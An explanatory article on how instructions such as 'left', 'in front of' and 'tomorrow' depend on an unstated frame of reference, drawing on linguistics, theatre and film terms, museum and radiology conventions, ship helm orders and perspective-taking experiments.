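# Instructions that depend on an unstated frame of reference

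## What a frame of reference is and how an instruction can leave it out

A frame of reference is the starting point and set of directions people use to interpret words such as "left", "behind", "next" and "tomorrow". Everyday instructions often leave it out. Someone says "put it on the left" without saying whose left, "move the meeting forward" without saying whether that means earlier or later, or "keep my version" about a file that several people have edited. Whoever carries out the instruction has to supply the frame, and two reasonable choices can produce opposite results. Linguists and psychologists have studied this problem for more than half a century, mostly with words for space. People now give such instructions to chatbots, image generators and robots as well as to each other.

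The same instruction can have very different readings. Suppose a person on the south side of a table is facing north, and a robot on the north side is facing south. A toy car sits between them with its bonnet pointing east. The person tells the robot, "Put the ball to the left of the car."

The ball goes west of the car if "left" means the person's left, and east if it means the robot's. The car also has its own left side, which is on the left of a driver facing forward. If the car points east, that is the north side, the one nearest the robot.

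One formula gives all three answers. Measure angles anticlockwise from east, so that east is 0°, north 90°, west 180° and south 270°, and write each direction as a pair of numbers: steps east, then steps north. Something that faces angle φ looks along (cos φ, sin φ). Its left is a quarter turn anticlockwise from there:

left(φ) = (−sin φ, cos φ)

The person faces 90°, where the sine is 1 and the cosine is 0, so the person's left is (−1, 0), one step west. The robot faces 270°, where the sine is −1 and the cosine is 0, so its left is (1, 0), one step east. The car faces 0°, so its left is (0, 1), one step north. Reversing the signs gives the vector for "right" in each case.

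All three readings use the same formula but different values of φ, which the instruction doesn't give. The angle between two readings is the difference between the two facing angles, which is 180° for the person and the robot and 90° for the person and the car. If the ball should sit 10 centimetres from the middle of the car, the person's spot and the robot's spot are 20 centimetres apart, and the person's and the car's are about 14 centimetres apart. Had the robot stood beside the person, with the car pointing away from both, φ would have been 90° for all three, and leaving it out would have done no harm because every reading would have given the same spot. Frames often line up like this, which is one reason people can leave the frame out without being misunderstood.

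### Three kinds of frame

In this scene, the ball is the target, the thing to place or find, and the car is the reference object, which the target goes next to. The linguist Stephen Levinson calls them "figure" and "ground". The standard classification of frames also comes from his work, and *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (Levinson, 1996) distinguishes three kinds.

In an object-centred frame (Levinson's "intrinsic" frame), directions come from the reference object's parts. English speakers assign those parts largely by use. For example, the front of a television is the side people look at, and the front of a car is the side that normally leads when it moves. This frame involves only the target and the reference object.

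A viewer-centred frame (Levinson's "relative" frame) needs a viewer as well as the two objects being related. The viewer is often the speaker but can also be the listener or an absent third party, as in "for John, the ball is in front of the tree". So the person's left and the robot's left belong to the same kind of frame, with different viewers. Levinson stresses this because older terminology confused the kind of frame with the identity of whoever is at its origin. A designer who tells a robot to use viewer-centred directions still needs to specify the viewer.

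An absolute frame uses bearings that hold regardless of any viewer or object, such as north and south. English speakers mostly use these for maps and large distances. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, in the Mexican community of Tenejapa also use them for objects on a table. Their land slopes down roughly to the north, so "downhill" has come to mean north and "uphill" south. Someone who wants one of two cups can ask for the uphill one, even on a flat surface. If the person in the scene had said "west of the car", the robot would only have needed to know where west is.

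Moving the person or turning the objects shows which frame a description uses. Suppose the ball is in place and the person walks to another side of the table. A description based on the person's left may now be false, while one based on the car's left or on a compass bearing is still true. If someone instead turns the car on the spot, only the description based on the car's left becomes false. If someone turns the car and the ball together, as though on a tray, the description based on the car's left stays true and the other two become false.

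So nobody can convert one kind of description into another without extra facts. A listener who hears "The ball is at the car's left" needs to know where the person stands and which way the car points to work out on which side of the car the person sees the ball. Levelt (1996), in *Perspective Taking and Ellipsis in Spatial Descriptions*, describes what each frame requires of the people using it. With a viewer-centred frame, they must keep track of each other's position and heading. With an object-centred frame, they must know how the object is turned and agree on which side is its front. With an absolute frame, they must keep their bearings, which they can lose in fog or inside a strange building.

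The choice is harder to see in English because "left", "right" and "front" are used in both the object-centred and the viewer-centred frame. Small differences in grammar sometimes show which frame is meant. In Levelt's examples, the same ball beside the same chair is "a ball to the right of it" from the speaker's viewpoint and "a ball to its left" by the chair's own sides. "To the left of the car" can be read either way, and speakers of the same language differ in which reading they favour.

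### When the reference object has no front

Suppose the toy car is replaced with a large blue ball, and someone asks for a small red ball "in front of" it. The object-centred reading is impossible because a ball has no front. The viewer has to assign the blue ball a front, which can be done in three ways. The table gives the results for the person looking north.

| Convention | What the viewer reverses | "In front of the ball" | "Behind" | "Left of" | "Right of" |
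|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection (usual in English) | front and back only | south, the near side | north | west | east |
| Rotation (reported for Tamil) | both axes | south, the near side | north | east | west |
| Translation (reported for Hausa) | neither | north, the far side | south | west | east |

English speakers treat the ball as if it faced them, so its front is the side nearest to them, but they use their own left and right. The Tamil convention also treats the ball as facing the viewer, but it reverses left and right too, so the ball's left is on the viewer's right. In the Hausa convention, the ball faces the same way as the viewer, so "in front of" the ball means farther away than the ball. The English pattern is the odd one of the three, and Levinson suspects that it combines two systems, with left and right based on the viewer and front and back based on the object.

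These are tendencies, and weaker ones than the labels suggest. Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015), in *Turn around to have a look?*, gave questionnaires, mostly to students, in Germany, the United States, China and Tonga. Each item showed an observer and two objects from above, and people chose among eight descriptions, such as "in front of" or "behind and to the left of". For objects without a front, on the items where an answer could reveal the convention, 63.6% of the US answers fitted reflection and 24.6% fitted translation. German speakers favoured reflection more strongly (79.7% against 8.7%). Mandarin speakers favoured translation (41.7% against 20.8%), as did Tongan speakers (54.8% against 11.5%). People may describe drawings seen from above differently from objects on a table in front of them, but the German, English and Tongan results agree with what earlier researchers had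 found by other methods.

Roughly a quarter of the American answers put "in front" on the far side, so two native English speakers sitting side by side, with the same viewpoint, can still disagree about where the red ball goes. Beller and colleagues also cite earlier work by the linguist Clifford Hill in which English-speaking adults often switched to the far-side reading when movement was involved.

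A correct result can also hide a misunderstanding. Suppose the person in the table scene follows the far-side convention from their own viewpoint, so they want the red ball to go north. The robot follows the usual English convention but applies it from its own side of the table, so it places the ball on its near side, which is also north. The ball lands where the person wanted it, even though the person and the robot used different viewpoints and different conventions. The next instruction, "now put one to the left", will go wrong. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a related bias in software. In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, they report that models which answer questions about pictures tended to apply English conventions to other languages.

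### "Tomorrow" and "my" work the same way

Space is only the most visible case. The philosopher David Kaplan worked out the general pattern for what linguists call deictic words, whose reference depends on who says them, where or when. Among them are "I", "my", "you", "here", "now" and "tomorrow". Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, separates two things that people loosely call the meaning of such a word. One is a fixed rule, known to every competent speaker, which he calls the word's "character". The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer. The other is what the word picks out on a given occasion, its "content". The occasion, or context, supplies a speaker, a time and a place, and the rule turns these into a content:

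rule + context → what the word picks out

"Tomorrow" always means the day after the day of speaking, so it refers to Tuesday when said on a Monday and Wednesday when said on a Tuesday. "My version" means Ana's version when Ana says it and Ben's when Ben says it. For "your", the context must also include someone being spoken to. *Kaplan on Demonstratives*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Washington, adds this role to Kaplan's list.

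The formula for "left" takes a facing angle and gives a direction. Similarly, the rule for "tomorrow" takes a day and gives a date, and the rule for "my" takes a person and gives an owner. To move a meeting "forward", the listener needs to know which direction along the calendar is meant, just as "left" requires knowing which direction across the table is meant. In each case, the listener can understand the word perfectly and still be unable to act, because the word doesn't supply the missing value.

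The likeness is limited. Kaplan holds that the rule for "I" or "tomorrow" leaves nothing to the speaker's choice, so "I" refers to whoever is speaking, even if that person points at somebody else. "Left" has no such rule to fix whose facing angle counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Indexicals* lists "left", "right" and "behind" among the words whose dependence on context philosophers dispute, and adds that if they do depend on it, the speaker's intentions seem to help settle their meaning. A robot can't hear those intentions, even when it can hear who is speaking.

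But "my" and "tomorrow" also become ambiguous when a message is received outside the context it was produced in, because there is then more than one context to choose from. Kaplan's example is an answering machine that plays "I am not here now". Callers take "now" to mean the moment of playback, not the moment of recording. Someone who finds a note on Tuesday that reads "do this tomorrow", written on Monday, has to decide whether it means Tuesday or Wednesday. "Tomorrow" still means the following day, but the reader doesn't know which day to count from.

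This differs from the ambiguity of a word like "bank". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "bank" has a few separate meanings fixed by convention, whereas "you" has one meaning but can refer to any number of people. Similarly, looking up "left" in a dictionary won't show whose left an instruction means. The distinction is a little less clear for spatial words, because Levinson leaves open whether a phrase like "in front of" has several meanings, one for each frame, or a single general meaning that covers them all.

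### Vagueness, and the wrong car

"Put the ball near the car" is also imprecise, but because "near" has no cut-off. Levinson points out that "near" carries no information about angle. If the person walks round the table or someone spins the car, the ball is still as near as before. Five centimetres is near and the far end of the room is not, but people become less sure in between. A helper can deal with that by aiming for the safe middle of the range. The helper can't compromise in the same way between the person's left and the robot's left, because the car already stands at the midpoint between those two spots.

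"Left" also has a vague boundary, since a ball need not sit at exactly 90° to count. Lee and colleagues, following earlier psychological work, accept anything within a half circle centred on the exact direction. By that standard, a ball north-west of the car is on the left both for the person, whose half circle is the western one, and for the car, whose half circle is the northern one. A loose standard can therefore sometimes hide a disagreement about frames, but not the one between the person and the robot, whose half circles lie on opposite sides. Deictic words have vague boundaries too. Kaplan notes that "here" and "now" leave open how large a place or how long a period they cover.

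A listener may also not know which object the speaker means. If there are two toy cars on the table, "to the left of the car, my left" has a complete frame, but the robot can't tell which car is meant. Kaplan's example is a speaker who points at two intertwined vines and says "that vine". A better gesture or a description such as "the red one" can identify the object, but it doesn't specify the frame. If an instruction leaves out the frame, a robot that asks "which car?" and hears "the red one" may still put the ball on the wrong side.

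### Why the gap goes unnoticed

According to Levelt, people seldom name the frame they are using when they talk about space, and mostly rely on tacit agreement. He also shows that this agreement can fail without anyone noticing. In his study, volunteers described patterns of coloured dots joined by lines, laid flat on a table, so that other people could draw them from a recording. Most speakers followed their gaze across the page, and described one pattern as "up, up, right, right, down, left". Others described the same pattern as a walk along the line, "straight, straight, turn right, straight, turn right, turn right". So the first group called the last step "left" and the second called the same step "right".

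Listeners who heard a gaze description usually drew the pattern correctly. Those who heard the pattern described as a walk tended to make a consistent mistake, taking "straight" to mean "up the page". The word "straight" was a clue, since a speaker following their gaze would have said "up", and Levelt was surprised that listeners ignored it completely. But the wrong frame still gave them a pattern they could draw.

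Speakers often miss the failure too. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud with a particular meaning in mind, then estimate whether the listener had understood. The speakers consistently overestimated how well they were understood. The University of Chicago Chronicle reported that listeners misunderstood 39% of the time but were still confident. In a later experiment by Lau and colleagues, reported in Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*, Chinese listeners thought they had identified the intended meaning 85% of the time, 41 percentage points too high. The speakers guessed 70%, 26 points too high. Both gaps imply that the listeners were actually right about 44% of the time.

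The sentences in Keysar and Henly's study were ambiguous in their grammar or in a single word, not in their frame of reference, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for "left". The pattern is still instructive, partly because a third group, overhearers who had been told what the speaker meant, did not systematically overestimate. Knowing the intended meaning is not enough to produce the illusion, and trying to convey it, as anyone giving an instruction does, seems to be part of the cause.

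A robot across the table that interprets "left" from its own camera's viewpoint puts 270° into the formula, gets one answer and moves the ball east. The calculation produces a second candidate direction only if a designer has built that in.

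## Stage left, camera left and other terms that fix the viewpoint

Some trades avoid this problem by using terms that specify the viewpoint. "Stage left" is the left of a performer on stage facing the audience, as the National Park Service's *Language of the Theater* explains. "House left" is the left of the audience facing the stage, so it is the same side as stage right. Film crews use "camera left" and "frame left", which both normally mean the left side of the image as a viewer sees it.

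Theatres also name the front-to-back axis. "Upstage" is towards the back wall and "downstage" is towards the audience, because stages once sloped down towards the seats. A stage manager can therefore write "Gardener X DSL" in the master copy of the script, and anyone who knows the notation can see that the gardener crosses to downstage left. Theatrecrafts.com's *Glossary of Terms* gives this example and adds that such notes are also used to rehearse understudies, who may have missed the original rehearsals.

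### One exit, four instructions

Suppose an actor stands in the middle of a stage, facing south towards the audience. A camera among the seats films north. The director wants the actor to "exit left".

The formula for "left" needs a facing angle, and each term supplies one. Stage left uses the angle of someone facing the audience, 270°, so it is east. House left uses the audience's facing angle, 90°, so it is west. Camera left is also west, because the camera points at 90°. The table adds two changes to the scene. In the first, the actor turns to face the back wall. In the second, the actor faces the audience again while the camera films from the back wall.

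| Instruction | Actor faces the audience | Actor's back is turned | Camera films from the back wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exit to your left" | east | **west** | east |
| "Exit stage left" | east | east | east |
| "Exit house left" | west | west | west |
| "Exit camera left" | west | west | **east** |

Stage left and house left depend on the building, so they never change, unlike "your left", which changes when the actor turns. In the terms used for the toy car, stage left belongs to an object-centred frame in which the stage is the object and its front is the side where the audience sits. Camera left belongs to a viewer-centred frame with the camera as the viewer, so it changes when the camera moves to the other side.

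"Your left" and "stage left" are the same side while an actor faces the audience. An actor who confuses the two will make no mistakes until a scene starts with their back to the audience. Similarly, a crew can treat "house left" and "camera left" as the same side until someone moves the camera to shoot from a different direction.

### Pictures, statues and patients

Museum staff have the same difficulty when they describe portraits and statues. In a portrait of someone looking out at the viewer, the sitter's left hand is on the viewer's right. Staff use "proper left" to mean the figure's own left, from an old sense of "proper" as "one's own". The term is especially useful for a statue that visitors can walk around, because "on the left as you look at it" depends on where the viewer is standing.

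Museums & Galleries of NSW's *Condition reports essentials* (2026) recommends "proper left" and "proper right" for recording damage. The British Museum's *Basic condition reporting handbook* (2022) uses "left hand facing" for the left side of the object as you look at it. Two conservators following different guides could therefore record the same chipped cheek on opposite sides. That does no harm as long as they write the terms in full. If either shortens the note to "left cheek", the next reader can't tell which system it came from.

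Plain "left" can change its meaning from one picture to the next. The Editing Company sets out a convention for describing artworks in which "left" means the viewer's left for a landscape or an abstract work, but the figure's own left when the picture shows a person. By this rule, the falcon in a Persian portrait of a prince is "on the right" because it is on the prince's right. It isn't obvious which left applies to a large landscape with one small shepherd in it.

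Radiologists usually display a chest X-ray as though the patient were facing them. The patient's right side, where most of the liver lies, therefore appears on the left of the screen. CT and MRI cross-sections follow the same layout, as if the viewer were looking up from the feet of a patient lying on their back. The written report uses the patient's own left and right, so a shadow "in the left lung" appears on the right of the screen.

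Radiographers mark X-rays with an L or an R because a flipped image can look normal. The marker matters even more for brain scans, because some researchers display them with the left of the brain on the viewer's left, the reverse of the usual layout.

Phones cause a similar problem with selfies. Most of them mirror the live preview from the front camera, so someone who raises their right hand sees it on the right of the screen, while an ordinary photograph would show it on the left. Depending on the model and settings, the phone may save the mirrored version or flip it back. On many video calls, people see a mirrored picture of themselves while everyone else sees an unmirrored one. If a colleague says "move to the left of the frame", a person who follows their own screen will step the wrong way, because the left of the frame is a different side of the room in each picture.

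### Where the theatre's terms fail

The simplest failure occurs when the listener doesn't know the term. A new volunteer sitting in the stalls may hear "stage left", recognise the word "left" and go to the wrong side, because nothing in the phrase shows that it has a special meaning. Software can fail in the same way, so an image generator may not follow "camera left" correctly.

A literal translation of "stage left" may refer to the opposite side of the stage. According to the *Glossary of Terms*, theatres in Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal name the sides from the audience's viewpoint. The Dutch "toneel links" literally means "stage left", but it is the side that British crews call stage right, so a touring company that translates the term word for word could put its scenery in the wrong wing.

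French avoids this problem by not using "left" and "right". The side to the actor's right, facing the audience, is the "côté jardin", or garden side, according to the Office québécois de la langue française's *côté jardin*. The other side is the "côté cour", or courtyard side. The names come from a theatre in the Tuileries Palace in Paris, which had a garden on one side and a courtyard on the other. An advantage of these names is that newcomers can't guess which side is which, so they have to ask.

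British crews also use "prompt side" and "opposite prompt", named after the prompt corner, where the stage manager or a deputy runs the show. The corner is traditionally at stage left, so "prompt side" means stage left and "opposite prompt" means stage right. But some theatres have no room there, or put the band there, and move the corner to stage right. Crews call this a "bastard prompt", and the *Glossary of Terms* records that stage right then becomes the "bastard side" and stage left the "opposite bastard". The usual side also differs between countries. Dictionary.com's entry for *prompt side* puts it on the actor's left in Britain and the actor's right in the United States. Because the prompt corner's position varies, "prompt side" is less dependable than a term that depends on where the audience sits.

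Backstage's *Challenges of Theatre in the Round* describes spectators surrounding the stage. An actor there faces the audience whichever way they turn, so stage left, defined as "the actor's left when facing the audience", could be any direction. Northern Virginia Community College's *Arena Stage (Theatre-in-the-Round)* notes that directors can't use the traditional stage areas. Crews sometimes use a clock face or the points of the compass instead, though a clock face works only after someone has decided where twelve o'clock is, perhaps at the main door.

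### "Starboard" and the tiller

A ship has a much clearer front than a round stage. Starboard is the right side of a ship for someone looking towards the bow, and port is the left. According to the US ocean agency NOAA, sailors use these words because the two sides stay the same whichever way a sailor is facing. Yet for centuries, an English-speaking officer who wanted to turn a ship to port gave the order "starboard".

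Helm orders referred to the movement of the tiller, the bar that turns the rudder. The bar and the rudder blade lie on opposite sides of the pivot, so when a helmsman pushes the bar to starboard, the blade swings to port, and a ship moving ahead turns to port. Crosbie's *A Note on Helm Orders After the Coming of Steam* (2012) cites a mention of "Port the Helm!" in an account of a voyage in 1580, and suggests that a helmsman who had grown up in small boats would have found the reversal natural.

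Officers kept giving helm orders by the direction of the tiller after ships were steered by wheel. *New Helm Orders* (New Zealand Herald, 1932) describes how, on the order "helm a-starboard", the helmsman turned the wheel to port and the bow swung to port. When First Officer William Murdoch ordered "hard a-starboard" on the Titanic in 1912, he was trying to swing the bow to port, away from the iceberg.

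Everyone on board knew which side was starboard, so the frame of reference was complete. But the order didn't specify whether the tiller or the bow should move to starboard. That makes it closer to the problem of the two toy cars than to the problem of whose left is meant. The result was just as bad, though, because the two readings turned the ship in opposite directions.

Helm orders became a practical danger when countries stopped agreeing on what they meant. In 1874 France decreed that on its merchant ships the words for port and starboard should refer to the ship's course, not the helmsman's movement. Norway, Sweden and Austria issued similar decrees. Ships often take on a local pilot to guide them into harbour, so a pilot trained under one system could now give orders to a crew trained under the other.

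The evidence that this sank ships is weaker than campaigners believed. William Stirling Lacon, who lobbied the British government on the subject, blamed mistaken orders for three collisions. Crosbie finds no support for this in the official reports on two of them, and in the third there was no evidence of how the order had been given. A German naval court blamed the helmsmen when the König Wilhelm sank another warship in 1878. A British scientific committee disagreed, because its experiments suggested that the ship's reversed propeller would have turned it that way even if the helm had been set correctly.

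In 1884, a pilot taking the French ship Indus along the Thames wanted to turn to port. By English custom, the order for a turn to port was "starboard", so he translated it and called "Tribord!" The French crew, who didn't follow that custom, turned the ship to starboard and hit a moored training ship, the Shaftesbury. In the court case that followed, the pilot got the blame.

### How the tiller orders ended

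The US Navy gave up tiller orders almost twenty years before Britain did, and it also replaced the words. Its *General Order No. 30* (1913), signed by Franklin D. Roosevelt as acting secretary, abolished "starboard" and "port" in steering orders from 1 July 1913. Officers had to say "right" or "left", meaning the direction in which the bow should turn. *Orders Governing the Movements of the Rudder* (1914), which replaced that order ten months after it took effect, also banned the word "helm" from commands about the rudder.

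Article 41 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, signed in London on 31 May 1929, set the international rule. It required governments to have steering orders on their ships given "in the direct sense" (Hong Kong Government Gazette, 1932). Britain enacted this in section 29 of the *Merchant Shipping (Safety and Load Line Conventions) Act 1932*. When a UK-registered British ship was going ahead, nobody on board could give a steering order containing "starboard" or "right" unless they intended the bow to move to the right. The same applied to "port" or "left" and a movement to the left. Each offence carried a fine of up to £50. Ireland enacted the same rule in the *Merchant Shipping (Helm Orders) Act, 1932*.

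The British rule took effect on 1 January 1933 and kept the old words, so the order "starboard" reversed its meaning. To guard against habit, the Board of Trade's *Helm or Steering Orders* (1932) told officers to say "wheel to starboard" or "wheel to port" at first. According to the Star (Christchurch)'s *Steering Orders* (1932), this wording was to last six months. The New Zealand Herald warned that without it, if the liner Mariposa came into Auckland's harbour that week and an absent-minded quartermaster heard plain "starboard", the ship might head towards an island instead. The Americans had probably faced less risk of this, since their helmsmen had no old habit attached to "right".

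### What a term needs

Conventions like these work best when everyone who acts on them has learned them, and one person who hadn't was enough to cause the Indus accident. Training alone may not be enough. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rudder orders* (1997) requires the US vessels it covers to have a notice at each steering station, in the helmsman's line of sight, showing which way to turn the wheel or lever for "right rudder".

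"Proper left" also needs an object whose front everyone can identify, and which either stays still or keeps the same sides when it moves, as a ship does. A sample report from Museums & Galleries of NSW describes a cane basket as loose "at one end of the handle". A reader couldn't tell from "proper left" which end was meant unless somebody had first decided which side of the basket was the front.

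Finally, the word should have no looser everyday use. "Starboard" meets this test, but "stage left" becomes plain "left" if someone drops "stage". The word should also sound different from its opposite. The left side of a ship used to be called "larboard", and Royal Museums Greenwich's *Port and starboard* quotes a sailor's dictionary of 1867 as saying that the Admiralty preferred "port" because it was harder to mistake for "starboard".

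The person and the robot at the table share no such training, and "left" alone can be read from more than one viewpoint. But the person can fix the viewpoint with a few more ordinary words, by asking for the ball "on my left" or, because the toy car has a front, "on the car's own left side".

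## How people choose and repair a spatial viewpoint in conversation

People rarely say whose left or right they mean. Tversky and Hard (2009), in *Embodied and disembodied cognition*, showed 190 American students a photograph of a bottle and a book on a table and asked where the book was in relation to the bottle. For 126 of them, the photograph also showed a man sitting on the far side of the table, so his left was their right. Of these students, 54% answered from their own side and 25% from the man's. The rest avoided left and right with answers such as "next to". Only 17 of the 126 made clear whose left or right they meant.

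The students had no practical reason to take the man's side. They weren't talking to him, and the experimenter who would read their answers saw the photograph the same way round as they did. When the photograph showed nobody, only 3% gave the answer that would fit someone sitting there. Whether the man was reaching for the book or just looking at it made no reliable difference.

In a second experiment, Tversky and Hard showed 154 students the photograph of the man reaching and varied the question. When asked where the book "is", 44% answered from their own side and 33% from his. When asked where he "places" the book, or where it "is placed", 22% answered from their own side and 50% from his. Mentioning the man but no action ("where is his book?") didn't make people more likely to answer from his side. Tversky and Hard suggest that people take an actor's viewpoint because it helps them understand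 what the actor is doing.

### What speakers do for a partner

In experiments published in 1993, the psychologist Michael Schober compared speakers who had a real partner with speakers who only imagined one. Pyers, Perniss and Emmorey report in *Viewpoint in the Visual-Spatial Modality* that the speakers used a viewpoint other than their own between 29% and 81% of the time, depending on the conditions. They took the partner's viewpoint more often when the partner saw the scene from 90° or 180° away, and more often still when the partner was imagined and couldn't ask questions.

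Galati and Avraamides (2013), in *Flexible spatial perspective-taking*, explain this by the pair's total effort. The speaker can use the easier description when the partner is there to ask "my left or yours?", but has to do more of the work in advance when the partner is absent. People also adjust as they learn about each other. When Schober later paired people who were good at spatial tasks with people who were poor at them, speakers with better spatial skills used their partner's viewpoint more as the conversation went on, and those with weaker skills used it less.

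In 2003, Mainwaring and colleagues tested the seemingly simpler explanation that speakers leave their own viewpoint out of politeness. They compared English speakers with Japanese speakers, whose culture has a reputation for great politeness. Both groups were more likely to leave their own viewpoint when the listener didn't know the layout than when the listener did. Politeness alone wouldn't explain that difference, because a listener who knows the layout deserves just as much politeness.

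The angle between the two people affects how hard it is to convert between their viewpoints. Suppose the speaker faces north. If the partner sits opposite, the speaker only has to swap "left" and "right". If the partner sits a quarter turn round the table and faces west, the partner's left is the side nearest the speaker, which is still one simple direction. But if the partner sits 135° round and faces south-west, the partner's left is halfway between the speaker's right and the side nearest the speaker, and no single everyday word describes that direction.

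Galati and Avraamides describe an experiment in which 18 pairs worked at three angles (90°, 135° and 180°). One person memorised seven objects on a table and then described them to a partner, who rebuilt the layout at another table. When speakers knew in advance where the partner would sit, 26% of their expressions at 90° used the partner's viewpoint and 15% used the speaker's. The figures at 180° were similar (24% and 16%). At 135° the preference reversed, with 8% using the partner's viewpoint and 42% the speaker's.

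In *Speakers, addressees, and frames of reference*, Schober (1995) instead concluded that the difficulty comes from speaking from any viewpoint but one's own, whatever the angle between the two viewpoints. The two results may be compatible because, as Galati and Avraamides note, earlier experiments had used only right angles and half turns.

### When the scene has its own top or front

Some candidate frames come from objects and gravity rather than from the people in a conversation. Carlson-Radvansky and Irwin (1993) asked when people would call one thing "above" another in a picture. "Above" is usually clear because the viewer's up, the object's top and the direction away from the ground all line up. The experimenters separated these directions by showing objects tipped over and by having viewers tilt their heads or lie down. People mostly used "above" for the side away from the ground,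 even when they were lying down. The object's own top had a weaker influence.

The same two psychologists then asked, in *Reference Frame Activation during Spatial Term Assignment*, whether people consider one frame at a time or several at once. Later researchers have mostly concluded that several become active and compete. Dobnik, Kelleher and Howes, in *Local Alignment of Frame of Reference Assignment in English and Swedish Dialogue*, summarise this work and add that "left", "right" and "behind" behave differently from "above". Gravity doesn't determine which directions they refer to, and if the reference object has a front, people tend to use the object's own sides. The toy car has a front, so people give more weight to its own left, which a ball wouldn't have.

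A whole arrangement can have a direction too. In another experiment that Galati and Avraamides report, 24 pairs worked with seven objects in a symmetrical layout with an obvious axis. Speakers favoured the partner's viewpoint when the partner sat in line with that axis. Pairs needed an average of about 115 turns of conversation to rebuild the layout when the partner sat in line with the axis, 167 when the speaker did, and 259 when neither did.

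### Which side listeners take

A listener who hears a bare "left" must, like the speaker, choose a viewpoint. In *Listeners invest in an assumed other's perspective despite cognitive cost*, Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011) ran three studies in which people at a computer followed a partner's spoken requests, such as "give me the folder on the right". The screen showed a table with two identical folders, and the partner sometimes sat on the opposite side, so the request could mean either folder.

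Duran and colleagues found that most listeners favoured one viewpoint, meaning that they used it on more than 70% of trials. About half of these listeners favoured their own viewpoint and about half favoured the partner's. Many took the partner's viewpoint even though their mouse movements showed that this was harder.

Listeners' beliefs about the partner also affected which viewpoint they used. They used their own viewpoint more when they thought the partner was a real person than when they thought it was simulated, presumably because a real person could have allowed for where the listener was sitting. They used the partner's viewpoint more when they believed the partner didn't know where they were sitting. This second effect almost follows logically, because someone who doesn't know where the listener is can hardly mean the listener's left.

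Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Individual Differences in Spatial Orientation Modulate Perspective Taking in Listeners*, ran a similar task online and analysed data from 159 native English speakers in the United States. Each heard eight ambiguous requests from a simulated partner across the table. Listeners tended to use their own viewpoint every time, the partner's every time, or each exactly half the time. Four requests used "left" or "right" and four used "front" or "back", so some listeners who split evenly may have consistently used one viewpoint for the first pair of words and the other for the second. Listeners' choices were related to their scores on a test of imagining themselves facing another way, but not to measures of social skill or self-control.

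Loy and Demberg intended "front" to mean the side of the table nearest the viewer, but some participants used a different frame and took it to mean the top of the screen. The analysis excluded 21 people who had picked the wrong object more than once when both partners sat on the same side.

### Settling on a viewpoint without naming it

In ordinary conversation, when someone guesses the wrong viewpoint, their partner usually reacts. Dobnik and colleagues recorded six pairs, two in English and four in Swedish, who typed messages to each other about a virtual table covered in mugs. The partners saw the table from opposite sides, and they had to work out which mugs each could see that were missing from the other's picture. An onlooker called Katie stood at a third side of the table and took no part.

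One exchange shows how a viewpoint can carry over. The first partner listed the mugs "from her right", meaning Katie's. Four messages later, the second partner described a mug as "on the left" without saying whose left, and still meant Katie's. The first partner then asked whether the white mug was "closer to katie" than the yellow and blue ones, rather than asking whose left was meant. Once that was settled, the second partner changed viewpoint and began a new list with "closest to me, from right to left".

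This was typical of the 1,392 messages. Pairs kept to one viewpoint for a few messages and then moved to another, although Dobnik and colleagues had expected each pair to converge on one. The speaker's viewpoint was only slightly more common than the partner's (33% against 29% of spatial messages in English, 39% against 36% in Swedish). An earlier pilot had suggested that a misunderstanding can be a good reason to switch. Switching also seems to take little mental effort. Tversky, Lee and Mainwaring (1999), in *Why do speakers mix perspectives?*, report that it takes a little extra effort while people are building up a picture of a scene, but not once they know it well.

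Repair is quicker when the partners can see what is happening. Galati and Avraamides describe an experiment by Clark and Krych in which one person directed another in building a Lego model. When the director could see the builder, the builder would hold a block over a likely spot, and the director would change the instruction in response. These pairs were faster and more accurate than pairs who couldn't see each other. In a task with maps on two computers, directors who couldn't see their partner's moves had to spend longer checking verbally.

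Partners then reuse what worked. In an example from *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), a pair needed 11 words to identify an item on the third round and four by the sixth. A pair that has agreed on what "left" means can shorten its instructions in the same way, and someone who joins late will hear only the short version.

A correction may not reveal which viewpoint the speaker is using. Suppose a person and a toy car both face north. The person asks a robot to put a ball to the left of the car. The robot puts it on its own left, to the east, and the person says, "No, the other side." This rules out the robot's viewpoint, but west is both the person's left and the car's left, so the robot can't tell which the person is using until someone turns the car.

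### What "your left" adds and costs

"Your left" and "my left" both specify whose viewpoint to use, but they differ in who has to convert between viewpoints. With "my left", the speaker describes what they see and the listener has to work out where that is. *Signatures of cognitive difficulty in perspective-taking* (2018) reports that listeners responded more slowly from the speaker's viewpoint than from their own, and more slowly when the two viewpoints were 135° apart than when they were 180° apart.

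A speaker who says "your left" does the conversion and may get it wrong. In the experiment with 18 pairs, the rebuilt layouts were less accurate when speakers used more expressions from the partner's viewpoint. Galati and Avraamides suspect conversion mistakes by the speakers, partly because the layouts were less distorted at 180°, where the conversion is a simple swap. When the layout was symmetrical and the partner sat in line with its axis, however, the rebuilt layouts were more accurate when speakers used more of these expressions.

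The instruction "put the ball on your left" can be completely clear and still lead the listener to put it on the wrong side. The listener can't detect this error from the words, whereas with a bare "left" they can notice the ambiguity and ask whose left the speaker means.

Pairs can also agree on a viewpoint once instead of specifying it in every phrase. Galati and Avraamides report that partners did this most often when they had known in advance that they would sit at 135° to each other, and that the listener often proposed using the speaker's viewpoint. Pairs finished in fewer turns when speakers who knew their partner's position used their own viewpoint more.

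### Differences between languages

Signers have a convention, which English speakers lack, of describing a spatial layout from their own viewpoint. To show that a table is on the left of a room, a signer places one hand to the left in the space in front of the body, and someone facing the signer sees the hand on the right. Pyers and colleagues report earlier work with pairs using eight different sign languages, in which the signers nearly always described pictures from their own viewpoint and the people watching nearly always chose the correct picture.

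Pyers and colleagues compared eight deaf users of American Sign Language with 18 hearing students who knew no sign language and had to gesture without speaking. Both groups showed left and right from their own viewpoint, but only the signers reliably understood their partner's descriptions. The gesturers lacked the signers' shared rule for interpreting them.

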